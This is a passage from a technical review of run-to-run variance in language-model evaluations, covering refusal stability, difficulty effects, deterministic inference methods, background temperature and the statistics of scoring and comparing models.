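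Many flips also depend on how many labels the judge uses. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the figure fell to 11.4%, so in more than half of the flipping requests the model moved only between refusing and partly answering. Counting partial answers as compliance instead lowered it to 17.8%.

### Copyright and self-harm requests

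Larsen calculated a stability index for each request, defined as the share of its 20 responses with the most common label. A request with an index below 0.8 counts as unstable. The unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects.

| Category | Requests | Average index | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
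| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

The models complied with 45.9% of copyright requests, more than in any other category. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the limits on copyrighted text unclear. This is plausible, but the labels could be uncertain too, because a judge may struggle to choose between partial and full compliance when a model recites a few lines of a text or gets them wrong.

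The collections carried no usable category labels, so Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and 292 of them matched no category. The category figures imply about 132 unstable requests (about 100 on copyright, 26 on hacking and 6 on misinformation), but the highest overall share that the paper reports for any model is 14.3%, or 125 requests. Either some requests fell into two categories or the figures come from different sets of labels. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable, but a true instability rate as high as 18% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The difference between self-harm and copyright is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the ranking of the other categories is uncertain.

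### A correlation that is partly arithmetic

Larsen also found that requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70 in the four models. Larsen concludes that models "waver" more on borderline requests.

Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. If a model can only refuse or comply, and it complies in 2 of 20 runs, its stability index is 0.9. The index falls to 0.7 at 6 of 20 and 0.5 at 10 of 20, then rises again as compliance goes above one half. The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, so most requests lie at the low end of compliance, where more compliance necessarily means less agreement between runs. On a set of requests that the models usually answered, the correlation would be positive for the same reason.

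The third label weakens the link, because a request that gets a mix of refusals and partial answers is unstable even if the model never complies. Even so, the correlation mostly reflects how often these models refuse. The stability scores are better evidence for borderline requests, since they show that some requests received mixed labels.

### How often does one run give the usual label?

Larsen calculated how often a single Llama 3.1 8B response has the same label as the majority, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The figure was 92.5% with the four temperatures pooled. Within a single temperature, it was 98.7% at 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.

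These averages are reassuring mainly because most requests are easy to classify. Under this judge, all 20 responses had the same label for 68% of requests. For the other 32%, a single response had a minority label about 23% of the time. A request's stability index is the chance that a randomly chosen response has the majority label, so a single run on a typical copyright request would give that label only about 57% of the time.

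The figures for fixed temperatures also somewhat overstate consistency, because each response counts toward the majority it is compared with. If a model were equally likely to refuse or comply, a response would still match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time.

Larsen's study shows that some requests receive mixed labels, but it can't show whether low-margin tokens are the cause, because Larsen did not record the models' token probabilities. Above temperature zero, a run can also turn from refusal to compliance when sampling happens to pick an unlikely token over a much more probable one. Testing the low-margin explanation would require the logits at the points where refusing and complying runs diverge.

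### Easy, medium and hard programming problems

Capability tests allow a more direct comparison because some benchmarks sort their problems by difficulty. Yuan and colleagues ran the three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench under their 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. They state in an appendix that accuracy varied "substantially more" on the medium and hard levels than on the easy one, but their tables don't support this for the hard level.

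The left half of the next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups in BF16, in percentage points. The right half gives the average variance per problem, which is the square of that standard deviation multiplied by the number of problems, as in the check on AIME. The published percentages imply 182 easy problems, 206 medium and 123 hard.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Variance per problem, easy | Medium | Hard |
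|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen (reasoning) | 1.67 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (reasoning) | 2.31 | 2.08 | 2.15 | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 1.44 | 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

All four models had their lowest variance per problem at the hard level. DeepSeek-Qwen solved about 73% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium and 5% of the hard, and its variance per problem was highest at the medium level. Each number is based on only 12 scores, so small differences mean little, but the sixfold gap between DeepSeek-Qwen's medium and hard levels is unlikely to be due to chance.

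The appendix's claim holds if we measure the spread relative to the score. The spread of 1.19 points on the hard problems is about a fifth of DeepSeek-Qwen's score there, while the spread of 1.67 points on the easy ones is about a fortieth. A researcher comparing two models on hard problems could easily mistake this spread for a large improvement.

The texts were less stable on harder problems. In FP16, the share of problems on which Qwen2.5's 12 texts were not all identical rose from 16% at the easy level to 35% at the medium level and 50% at the hard level. Llama-3.1's share rose from 42% to 48% and 59%. Yet neither model's accuracy on the hard problems changed across the 12 setups, because the programs that differed were still wrong.

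Comparisons between whole benchmarks are less useful for this question. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the best and worst scores of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, differed by more than 20 points over 64 sampled runs of AIME'24 and by about five points over 16 runs of OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. This contrast is weak evidence about difficulty, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and more runs give more chances of an extreme score. The study does add to the evidence on model size, since it found unstable scores in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

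### Item pass rates in commercial models

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the variance of individual items in 16 models, most of them commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted every program the models wrote to the site's automatic judge. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it.

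With the more detailed prompt, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of problems. Averaging the published variances within three groups of models gives a rise and a fall:

| Average score | Models | Average variance per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 3 | 0.023 |
| 45% to 75% | 9 | 0.059 |
| Above 80% | 4 | 0.048 |

Qwen-Turbo had the second-lowest score, 34.7%, and was the most stable model, with a variance of 0.011. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 86.7%, and a variance of 0.039. The weaker models here failed more problems but failed them consistently, so they were not less stable.

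The overall score is only a rough guide to stability, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores (54.1% and 53.3%), but Gemini's variance was about twice as high (0.087 versus 0.042). If Gemini had had a 54.1% chance of passing every problem, its variance would have been 0.248. A score near one half can come from many borderline problems, or from equal numbers of problems that the model always passes and always fails.

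Five runs can't distinguish a problem the model always fails from one it rarely solves. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 will fail all five runs 77% of the time, so some problems that look stable are not completely stable. The variances also include some noise from the judge, because 7.3% of runs exceeded a time limit and identical code can take different times to run. Zhou and colleagues do not break the variances down by LeetCode's difficulty levels.

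Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, drew about 1,000 answers to each MATH500 question, enough to measure even low pass rates. If a model's average accuracy is $m$, its pass rates on individual questions roughly follow the distribution that statisticians call $\text{Beta}(m, 1-m)$, which is U-shaped, with most questions near 0 or 1. For this distribution, the average variance per question works out as

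$$\overline{p(1-p)} = \frac{m(1-m)}{2}$$

This gives 0.125 for a test on which the model scores 50%, and 0.024 for one on which it scores 5%. A very hard test should therefore have about a fifth of the instability per item of a moderately hard one. Wang draws a related conclusion, that when the chance of success is close to zero, an evaluator would learn a great deal from a success but learns almost nothing from a failure, which is the usual result.

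The variances that Zhou and colleagues measured are below what this formula predicts, probably because they used a low temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that differences between runs contributed more variance than differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2, while the total variance was similar. Lowering the temperature seems to push pass rates towards 0 or 1, so an item that is borderline at 0.8 may be stable at 0.2. Whether an item is borderline therefore depends on both the model and the temperature.

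*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests how consistently models reason over repeated runs, found that the variance persisted under greedy decoding, so temperature doesn't account for all of it. Some of the systems it tested search through many possible steps and use a model to rate them, and it found that errors in those ratings spread through the search. Runs of such a system can diverge at many more points than runs of a model that gives a single answer.

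### Stable failures

The evidence on very hard problems supports the same conclusion. *PROBE* (2026), a programming benchmark with four difficulty levels, reports both the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of five does. At the easiest level, the models' success rates ranged from 39% to 77% for one attempt and from 53% to 84% for five. At the hardest level, they ranged from 2% to 20% for one attempt and from 6% to 31% for five.

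Of those models, the one that did best with a single attempt solved 20% of the hard problems, and it solved at most 31% with five attempts. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success on every problem, five attempts would have solved 67%. The successes must therefore come mostly from a minority of problems. On average, all five attempts failed on at least 69% of the problems, so some of the hardest problems are borderline, but most are stable failures.

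A model can also settle on a wrong answer within a single chain. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) cuts a reasoning chain partway through, has the model continue it many times, and measures how often the continuations reach the original answer. Some models settled on a wrong answer very early, and chains that ended in correct answers were not always more stable than those that ended in wrong ones.

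Signs of uncertainty within one run can mislead for the same reason. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures instability from token to token, not from run to run. On school maths problems and questions that combine several facts, runs with higher instability were correct less often. On ReClor, a multiple-choice reading test, the relationship reversed for Llama-3.2-1B. Most of its errors came from runs with low instability, and its rare correct answers came from runs with more. An evaluator who reruns only the items where a model seems unsure would miss these confident errors, although rerunning those items would probably produce the same wrong answers.

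### Margins, length and instability in one dataset

A complete explanation would connect the margins between the top tokens, the length of the reasoning chain and the pass rate for the same items, but none of these studies connects all three.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured length and correctness in *Know When to Stop*. They generated 32 chains for each of 30 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy fell steadily as the chains got longer. But harder problems may simply produce longer chains, and that analysis did not compare long and short chains for the same problem. They counted phrases that express doubt or contradiction rather than measuring token margins. *RelayGen* (2026) covers margins and length. It tracked the gap between the two most probable tokens along chains that Qwen3-32B wrote for competition maths and science questions. The gap rose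 and fell considerably, but the paper did not examine whether the answers changed between runs.

Yuan and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They collected probability gaps, answer lengths and results under 12 setups for the same models, but reported each only as an average or a distribution over a whole benchmark. Their published tables therefore can't show whether the problems with the most near-ties were the ones whose results changed.

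The one exact link between tokens and items is that the item's variance, $p(1-p)$, limits the number of strong forks in a sampled run. Some token choices must therefore affect whether the answer is correct on a borderline item, but none can on an item that the model always fails, even if the text has many near-ties. This link applies only to random sampling, and it does not show how large the margins are at the tokens that affect correctness.

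A joint dataset would therefore need many runs per item, under both greedy decoding and sampling, with the top logits saved at every step. Researchers could then check whether, among items of similar length and difficulty, those with more near-ties had less stable results. They would also need to generate continuations from the near-ties, because a simple count would include harmless choices between synonyms.

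## Does deterministic inference solve the problem for evaluators?

With deterministic inference, a server returns the same text whenever it receives the same prompt, settings and seed, whatever other requests it is handling. Several methods achieve this or come close. They address numerical nondeterminism, but they don't measure how often a model would pass a borderline item if it were sampled again.

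### Fixing the order of addition

The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Willison (2025) notes on a technology blog that the team also released code that can run Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Gond and colleagues report that vLLM and SGLang had adopted the approach by January 2026. In SGLang, an operator turns it on with one option when starting the server.

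Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't change how they divide the work to suit the batch. Gond and colleagues timed one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B. Nvidia's standard kernel reached 527 trillion operations per second, and Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion.

The loss is smaller for whole answers. LMSYS found in September 2025 that SGLang took 34% longer on average in its deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% longer for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. Gond and colleagues found that the same mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36%. The two results agree, since taking 34% longer means about 26% fewer tokens per second. Waiting times can grow much more on a busy server, probably because requests queue. At 12 requests per second, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds, and at 18 per second it rose from 2.84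 to 10.6 seconds.

This slowdown affects every request in the batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In another of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, and it guaranteed identical results only when the model ran on one or two GPUs. LMSYS planned to remove both limits, so evaluators should check the current release. The method can work with mixture-of-experts models, since the model in the Feynman test is one.

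### Checking the tokens afterwards

Gond and colleagues built a system called LLM-42 to avoid slowing every request. It relies on the fact that most standard kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same size. For each request that needs determinism, the server repeats four steps:

1. It generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It feeds those tokens back through the model in a single pass, which always has the same size, and notes which token this pass would choose at each position.
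3. It keeps the generated tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the cached results for those tokens with the ones from the checking pass, because rounding errors left in the cache could flip a later token.

Checking many tokens at once is efficient, but an early mismatch in a long stretch wastes more work. The server had to recompute about 7% of its output with stretches of 32 tokens and 46% with stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

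When one request in 11 needed determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, more than twice the rate of SGLang's deterministic mode. The advantage was smaller when every request needed determinism, as an evaluator may require. LLM-42 was still faster in seven of eight workloads, but 6% slower in the other. All these tests used one model with 8 billion parameters.

Batch-invariant kernels and LLM-42 keep the order of addition constant on a particular setup. A different type of GPU or a new kernel version can still produce different text.

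### Using more digits

Higher precision makes flips rarer across setups too, but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues state that running a model entirely in FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Du and colleagues measured only 38% more latency for FP32 arithmetic on an A10G GPU, so the slowdown depends on the setup.

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to reduce memory use. It stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before multiplying, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. When they ran DeepSeek-Qwen on MATH500 with LayerCast, its output differed between setups on fewer than 3.4% of the problems. The table shows the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across six A100 setups, in percentage points.

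| Test | BF16 | LayerCast | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 5.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 1.76 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The improvement is smallest on the hard programming problems, where the reasoning chains are long enough that a token can still change late in a run, even in FP32. With either LayerCast or full FP32, the model solved six of the 123 problems in some setups and seven in others.

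Du and colleagues' repair, which recomputes the logits in FP32 only where the top two are nearly tied, adds far less overhead. They report less than 4% extra latency, and measured 1.4% on an A10G, with 11% more peak memory. But the repair only works with small batches. It raised the share of matching texts by 17 percentage points at a batch size of 1 and not at all at 8. Combining it with FP32 arithmetic throughout the model recovered 5 points at a batch size of 8. They tested only greedy decoding, and recommend the repair for batches of up to four. Most evaluators run many prompts at once to save time, so they would gain little from it. For exact replay, Du and colleagues advise fixing the whole numerical configuration or using higher precision throughout.

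### What exact replay is good for

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one of 500 test runs. On an ordinary server, developers might need hundreds more runs to see it happen again. On a deterministic server, they can repeat that run with the same seed, record the model's internal state at the step where it chose to delete the file, and check whether a proposed fix prevents the deletion. Determinism also helps engineers find software bugs that appear only when certain requests share a batch, which is one reason Gond and colleagues want it.

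An auditor who reruns a model to confirm that it produced a logged transcript needs a deterministic server and the same setup as the original run, including the number format. Otherwise the rerun may not reproduce the log, even if nobody has tampered with it.

Deterministic inference also helps with controlled comparisons, but less than it might seem to. If an evaluator adds a sentence to a prompt and the answer changes on a deterministic server, the added sentence caused the change, because the server rules out rounding noise. But that doesn't mean the sentence made the model better or worse at the task. Suppose an item has a pass rate of one half with either prompt and the two results are independent. If each prompt is run once, one will pass and the other fail half the time. A deterministic server will reproduce that difference on every rerun, which can make it look well established.

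### The argument against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference hides what matters most about a language model. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, not a single answer.
2. The model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare failures are all properties of that distribution.
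3. An evaluator who sees one deterministic answer per prompt misses these properties, and optimising for such tests encourages models to learn the quirks of the test.
4. Developers should therefore aim for stable distributions and stable meaning, and not make identical text the default goal.

Step 1 is how these models work. Step 2 matters most for borderline items, since one run on a stable item usually gives the same outcome as nearly every other run would.

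Joshi and colleagues illustrate near-ties with an unfinished recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". The model gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, so their logits differ by only about 0.002. A deterministic server might write "eggs" every time, but another type of GPU, or an extra comma in the prompt, could make it write "butter" every time. In either case it would pass any test of repeatability, even though the two words are almost equally likely.

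The paper reports four experimental findings in support of step 3:

- **Instruction-following:** single deterministic runs underestimated both what models could do and how often they failed when the wording of a prompt changed.
- **Emergent abilities:** abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models under sampling vanished from the results under greedy decoding.
- **Reasoning:** methods that compare several reasoning chains did much worse when the chains had to be deterministic.
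- **Safety:** deterministic runs missed rare harmful answers that appeared when the team sampled many answers and varied the prompts.

These findings concern evaluations that use one greedy run per prompt, so they don't show that batch-invariant kernels do harm. To test that, evaluators would draw the same number of random samples with and without such kernels and compare the results.

Yuan and colleagues' data support the narrower criticism. DeepSeek-Qwen scored 43.3% on AIME with greedy decoding in FP32, but averaged 54.4% with 64 sampled answers per problem at temperature 0.7. On MATH500, the averages were 86.8% for greedy decoding and 90.8% for sampling. The greedy scores were almost perfectly repeatable but were poor estimates of how well the model does at the temperature a user might choose. Larsen's refusal tests also fit the safety claim, since all four models gave mixed results on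 more requests at temperature 1 than at 0.

### Sampling on a deterministic server

A deterministic server can still sample. It returns the same text for the same prompt and seed, but an evaluator can vary the seed. SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, accepts a separate seed for each request at temperatures above zero. An evaluator can therefore search for rare harmful answers across many seeds, then replay any that turn up. Methods that compare several reasoning chains can use a different seed for each chain. Joshi and colleagues consider it a drawback of determinism that anyone who finds a harmful prompt can reliably reproduce the result, but this helps a developer who is trying to fix the problem.

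Leaving rounding noise in place is also a poor way to explore the distribution. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25%, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks the less likely one a quarter of the time, but greedy decoding with rounding noise would almost never pick it.

The two sides disagree less than the paper's subtitle suggests with its claim that "deterministic inference kills". Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update has not broken anything) and some scientific audits. The remaining question is whether determinism is worth its drawbacks when nobody needs an exact replay.

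An evaluator who only wants an average over many sampled runs probably doesn't need deterministic inference. Yuan and colleagues repeated their sampled AIME tests in six setups, and they appear to have reused the same seeds, since Qwen2.5's FP32 scores were identical in all six. In BF16, DeepSeek-Qwen's average score had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. Wang's formula for the typical variance of an item gives standard deviations of about 1.6 and 0.8 points from fresh random draws alone. Rounding therefore seems to have changed these averages no more than a new seed would, although Yuan and colleagues describe limited precision as an additional source of variance.

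### What an outsider can learn through an API

Many evaluators can use commercial models only through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's servers. They usually can't switch to batch-invariant kernels or see the batch size, GPU type or number format. They can still send the same request many times, count the distinct answers and note where the texts first differ.

Rounding is only one possible cause of those differences. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider may update a model without changing its name. OpenAI's API accepts a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" to help users notice changes in its systems, but the company promises only "mostly consistent" results. If the fingerprint changes between two runs, their texts may differ for a reason other than rounding.

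Identical answers also don't prove that inference is deterministic. The server's load may not have changed during the test, the answers may have been too short to reach a point where two tokens were almost equally likely, or the provider may have returned a stored copy of an earlier answer.

### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose summarising a system's hidden variation in one number. Let $I$ stand for the conditions on the server, such as the batch, hardware and load. Let $T_n(I)$ be the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal temperature of zero. The background temperature is the average over the conditions a user might encounter:

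$$T_{\text{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[T_n(I)\right]$$

Outsiders can't get a noise-free copy of a commercial model, so Messina and Scotta compared each system with a small open model that they ran on their own machines. Their main reference model, SmolLM3-3B, answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It answered each question 32 times at each of several temperatures, using at most 32 tokens per answer. For each question, they calculated the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

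They then asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero, and looked for the reference temperature that gave the most similar set of 200 shares. They compared the sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The closest match was at a temperature of 0.05, with a distance of 0.12. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B as the reference and averaged the two estimates. For three other systems, they used only the first 30 questions.

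| System tested | Estimate from SmolLM3 | Estimate from Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These temperatures are plausible. Sampling at temperature $T$ is equivalent to adding random noise to the gap between two logits, with a standard deviation of about $1.8T$. At a temperature of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.09, only about 2.4 times the typical change of 0.037 that Du and colleagues estimated for TinyLlama.

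The exact values are much less certain. The two reference models gave estimates for gpt-4.1-nano that differ by a factor of two, because the same temperature changes more answers in a model with more near-ties. The method therefore can't separate the amount of noise in a system from the number of near-ties. With only 30 questions, distances of up to about 0.35 can easily arise by chance. In the gpt-4.1-nano test, every reported temperature from 0.03 to 0.08 gave a smaller distance than that, so the test can't distinguish 0.065 from 0.075.

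The 32-token limit is a bigger problem for studying long reasoning. The answers about Richard Feynman first diverged after more than 100 tokens, so this method would have given that prompt a background temperature of zero. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 means only that the openings of its answers to 30 questions never varied.

Messina and Scotta also suggest that if one model beats another by less than the background temperature, the difference may be noise. But temperatures and score differences are in different units, so a background temperature of 0.075 doesn't mean that scores vary by 7.5 percentage points.

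Using a single number also means treating rounding errors as if they were random sampling. Sampling noise is new at every token of every run, but rounding errors repeat exactly when the same conditions recur, so a system may switch between a few fixed texts instead of varying freely.

An average can also hide the questions that an evaluator most needs to find. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions many times. One gives its most common answer in 95% of runs on every question. The other gives the same answer every time on 90 questions and splits evenly between two answers on the other ten. The most common answer's average share is 95% for both systems, so an evaluator can find the second system's ten borderline questions only by looking at the results for each question.

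## How should hard cases be run, scored and reported?

Suppose a model always passes 80 of the 100 items on a test and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 20, which are borderline. Its expected score is 90%. If runs are independent, the number of borderline items it passes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}$, or about 2.2. The standard deviation between runs is therefore 2.2 percentage points for the total score and 11.2 percentage points for the score on the borderline items alone.

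Two runs typically disagree on about 10 items, half of the borderline ones, but most of those differences cancel in the total. An evaluator who sees only scores of 89% and 91% might conclude that the model is very consistent, because the disagreements are visible only in the results for each item.

### Items that failed once

Evaluators often save and study the items a model failed. In this example, one run produces about 10 failures. If the evaluator reruns those 10 items on the unchanged model, about 5 will pass. A developer who edited the prompt between the two runs could easily credit the edit with fixing half the failures. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. To guard against it, the developer can also rerun the same items with the original prompt. If the edit did nothing, the model will pass about half of them with either prompt.

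The list of failures also misses the 10 or so borderline items that happened to pass. Running the whole test five times would give mixed results on about 19 of the 20 borderline items. It would miss more of the items with pass rates closer to 0 or 1, since an item with a pass rate of 0.9 will pass all five runs 59% of the time.

Evaluators should select items with one set of runs and measure their pass rates with another, because a pass rate calculated from the runs used to select the items will be biased.

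For borderline items, a majority vote over several runs discards information that the pass rate keeps. Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and up to ten when pooling temperatures, so that the majority label usually matches the one from the full set of runs. But if a model complies with a harmful request in 45% of runs, the majority label is "refusal", and more runs only make that label more certain.

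### More runs or more items?

Let $p_i$ be the pass rate of item $i$, and suppose the model attempts each of $N$ items $K$ times. The average result on one item has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The test score is the average over the items, so if the evaluator repeats the same test, its variance is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{same items}} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}$$

This is the right formula when the evaluator cares about these particular items. Someone who wants to know how the model does on problems of this general kind must also allow for the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population. The variance then has two parts:

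$$\text{Var}_{\text{new items}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much pass rates differ between items, and extra runs can't reduce it. In the invented test, the average pass rate is 0.9, so $\text{Var}(p) = 0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.04$. The average of $p(1-p)$ is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. The table gives the square roots of the two variances, in percentage points.

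| Runs per item | If the same 100 items are run again | If 100 new items are drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.0 |

With a budget of 400 runs, one run on each of 400 similar items would give an uncertainty of 1.5 points in the estimated score for the wider population of items, while four runs on each of 100 items would give 2.3. New items are therefore a better use of the runs when estimating a general score, but studying particular hard cases requires running those cases repeatedly.

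Treating five runs of 100 items as 500 independent results is a common mistake. It gives an uncertainty of 1.3 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Miller warns against it and points out that related items cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variance. Suppose each borderline item has a one-token answer and a pass rate close to one half. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so perhaps 10 of the items always pass and 10 always fail. Runs now agree perfectly, but $\text{Var}(p)$ has risen from 0.04 to 0.09. The uncertainty about the wider population is 3.0 points, and more runs will not reduce it. The average can also shift, and in one of Miller's examples it rises from 67%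 to 75%. Evaluators should lower the temperature only if they want to know how the model behaves at the lower setting.

### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same items, the evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and averaging the differences. If the same items are hard for both models, most of the variation between items cancels out.

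Suppose a new version of the model in the example has the same pass rate on every item as the old one. The table gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores, in percentage points.

| | 1 run per item | 10 runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Each version gets its own sample of 100 items | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Both versions get the same 100 items | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If two equally good versions of a model are each run once, one may well score 3 points higher than the other. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, warns that a gain of that size from a single run is "usually noise" on small benchmarks.

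Wang measured these effects on more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between items, so averaging over runs helped considerably. On the 164 HumanEval problems, the scores of two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over runs together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

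Wang also warns against relying only on the spread between runs. If one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both give the same answers on every run, each model's spread is zero. The first model could still score higher on another set of 100 questions.

An evaluator can calculate in advance how small a difference between two models a test is likely to detect. In an example from Miller with 198 items, one run per item gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points. Ten runs per item give the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points.

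### Small benchmarks and many seeds

The sampled AIME'24 tests by Yuan and colleagues show how much averaging over runs stabilizes a score. For each of the four models, the table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the average score across the six setups, which had different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. It covers averages over 16 and over 64 runs per problem.

| Model | BF16, 16 runs | 64 runs | FP16, 16 runs | 64 runs | FP32, 16 runs | 64 runs |
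|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 1.72 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 1.51 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

In theory, four times as many runs should halve the spread. The fall from 1.72 to 0.37 is much larger, and in one case the spread rose slightly. But a standard deviation calculated from six scores is very imprecise, and the geometric mean of the 11 non-zero reductions is a factor of 2.1, close to the expected 2.

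The same imprecision probably explains the exceptions to the paper's claim that higher precision gives steadier averages. With 64 runs, DeepSeek-Qwen's spread was twice as large in FP32 as in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems. Across all their sampling tests, FP16 gave steadier averages than FP32 in 4 of 12 cases.

A score can be inaccurate even if it varies little between setups. Qwen2.5's FP32 spread is zero, but probably only because the setups reused the same seeds. New seeds would have changed its 16-run average by about one point, according to Wang's formula for the typical variance of an item.

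Yuan and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use BF16 may need "substantially more runs" than those using higher precision. Their data support this if the goal is to reproduce a particular score, but are weak evidence that BF16 makes the average score a worse estimate of the model's ability.

To measure the effect of seeds, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME'24, MATH500 and the 40 competition problems of AMC'23. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent results on a 30-problem test such as AIME'24 can't have an expected standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later table of ten-seed results, the largest standard deviation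 for AIME'24 is 8.9 points.

They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size, and their retests show why. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. Over ten seeds, the best of the three Open-RS models scored 31.3% on AIME'24 and its base model scored 28.7%. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors.

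The team also found that a model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Chance may explain much of this difference. If each cluster ran ten seeds, as in most of the paper, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by 3 to 6 points even if hardware had no effect.

### Failures that never appeared

In the invented test, we simply assumed that 80 items always pass. No finite number of runs can establish that. If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $K$ independent runs is

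$$1-(1-p)^K$$

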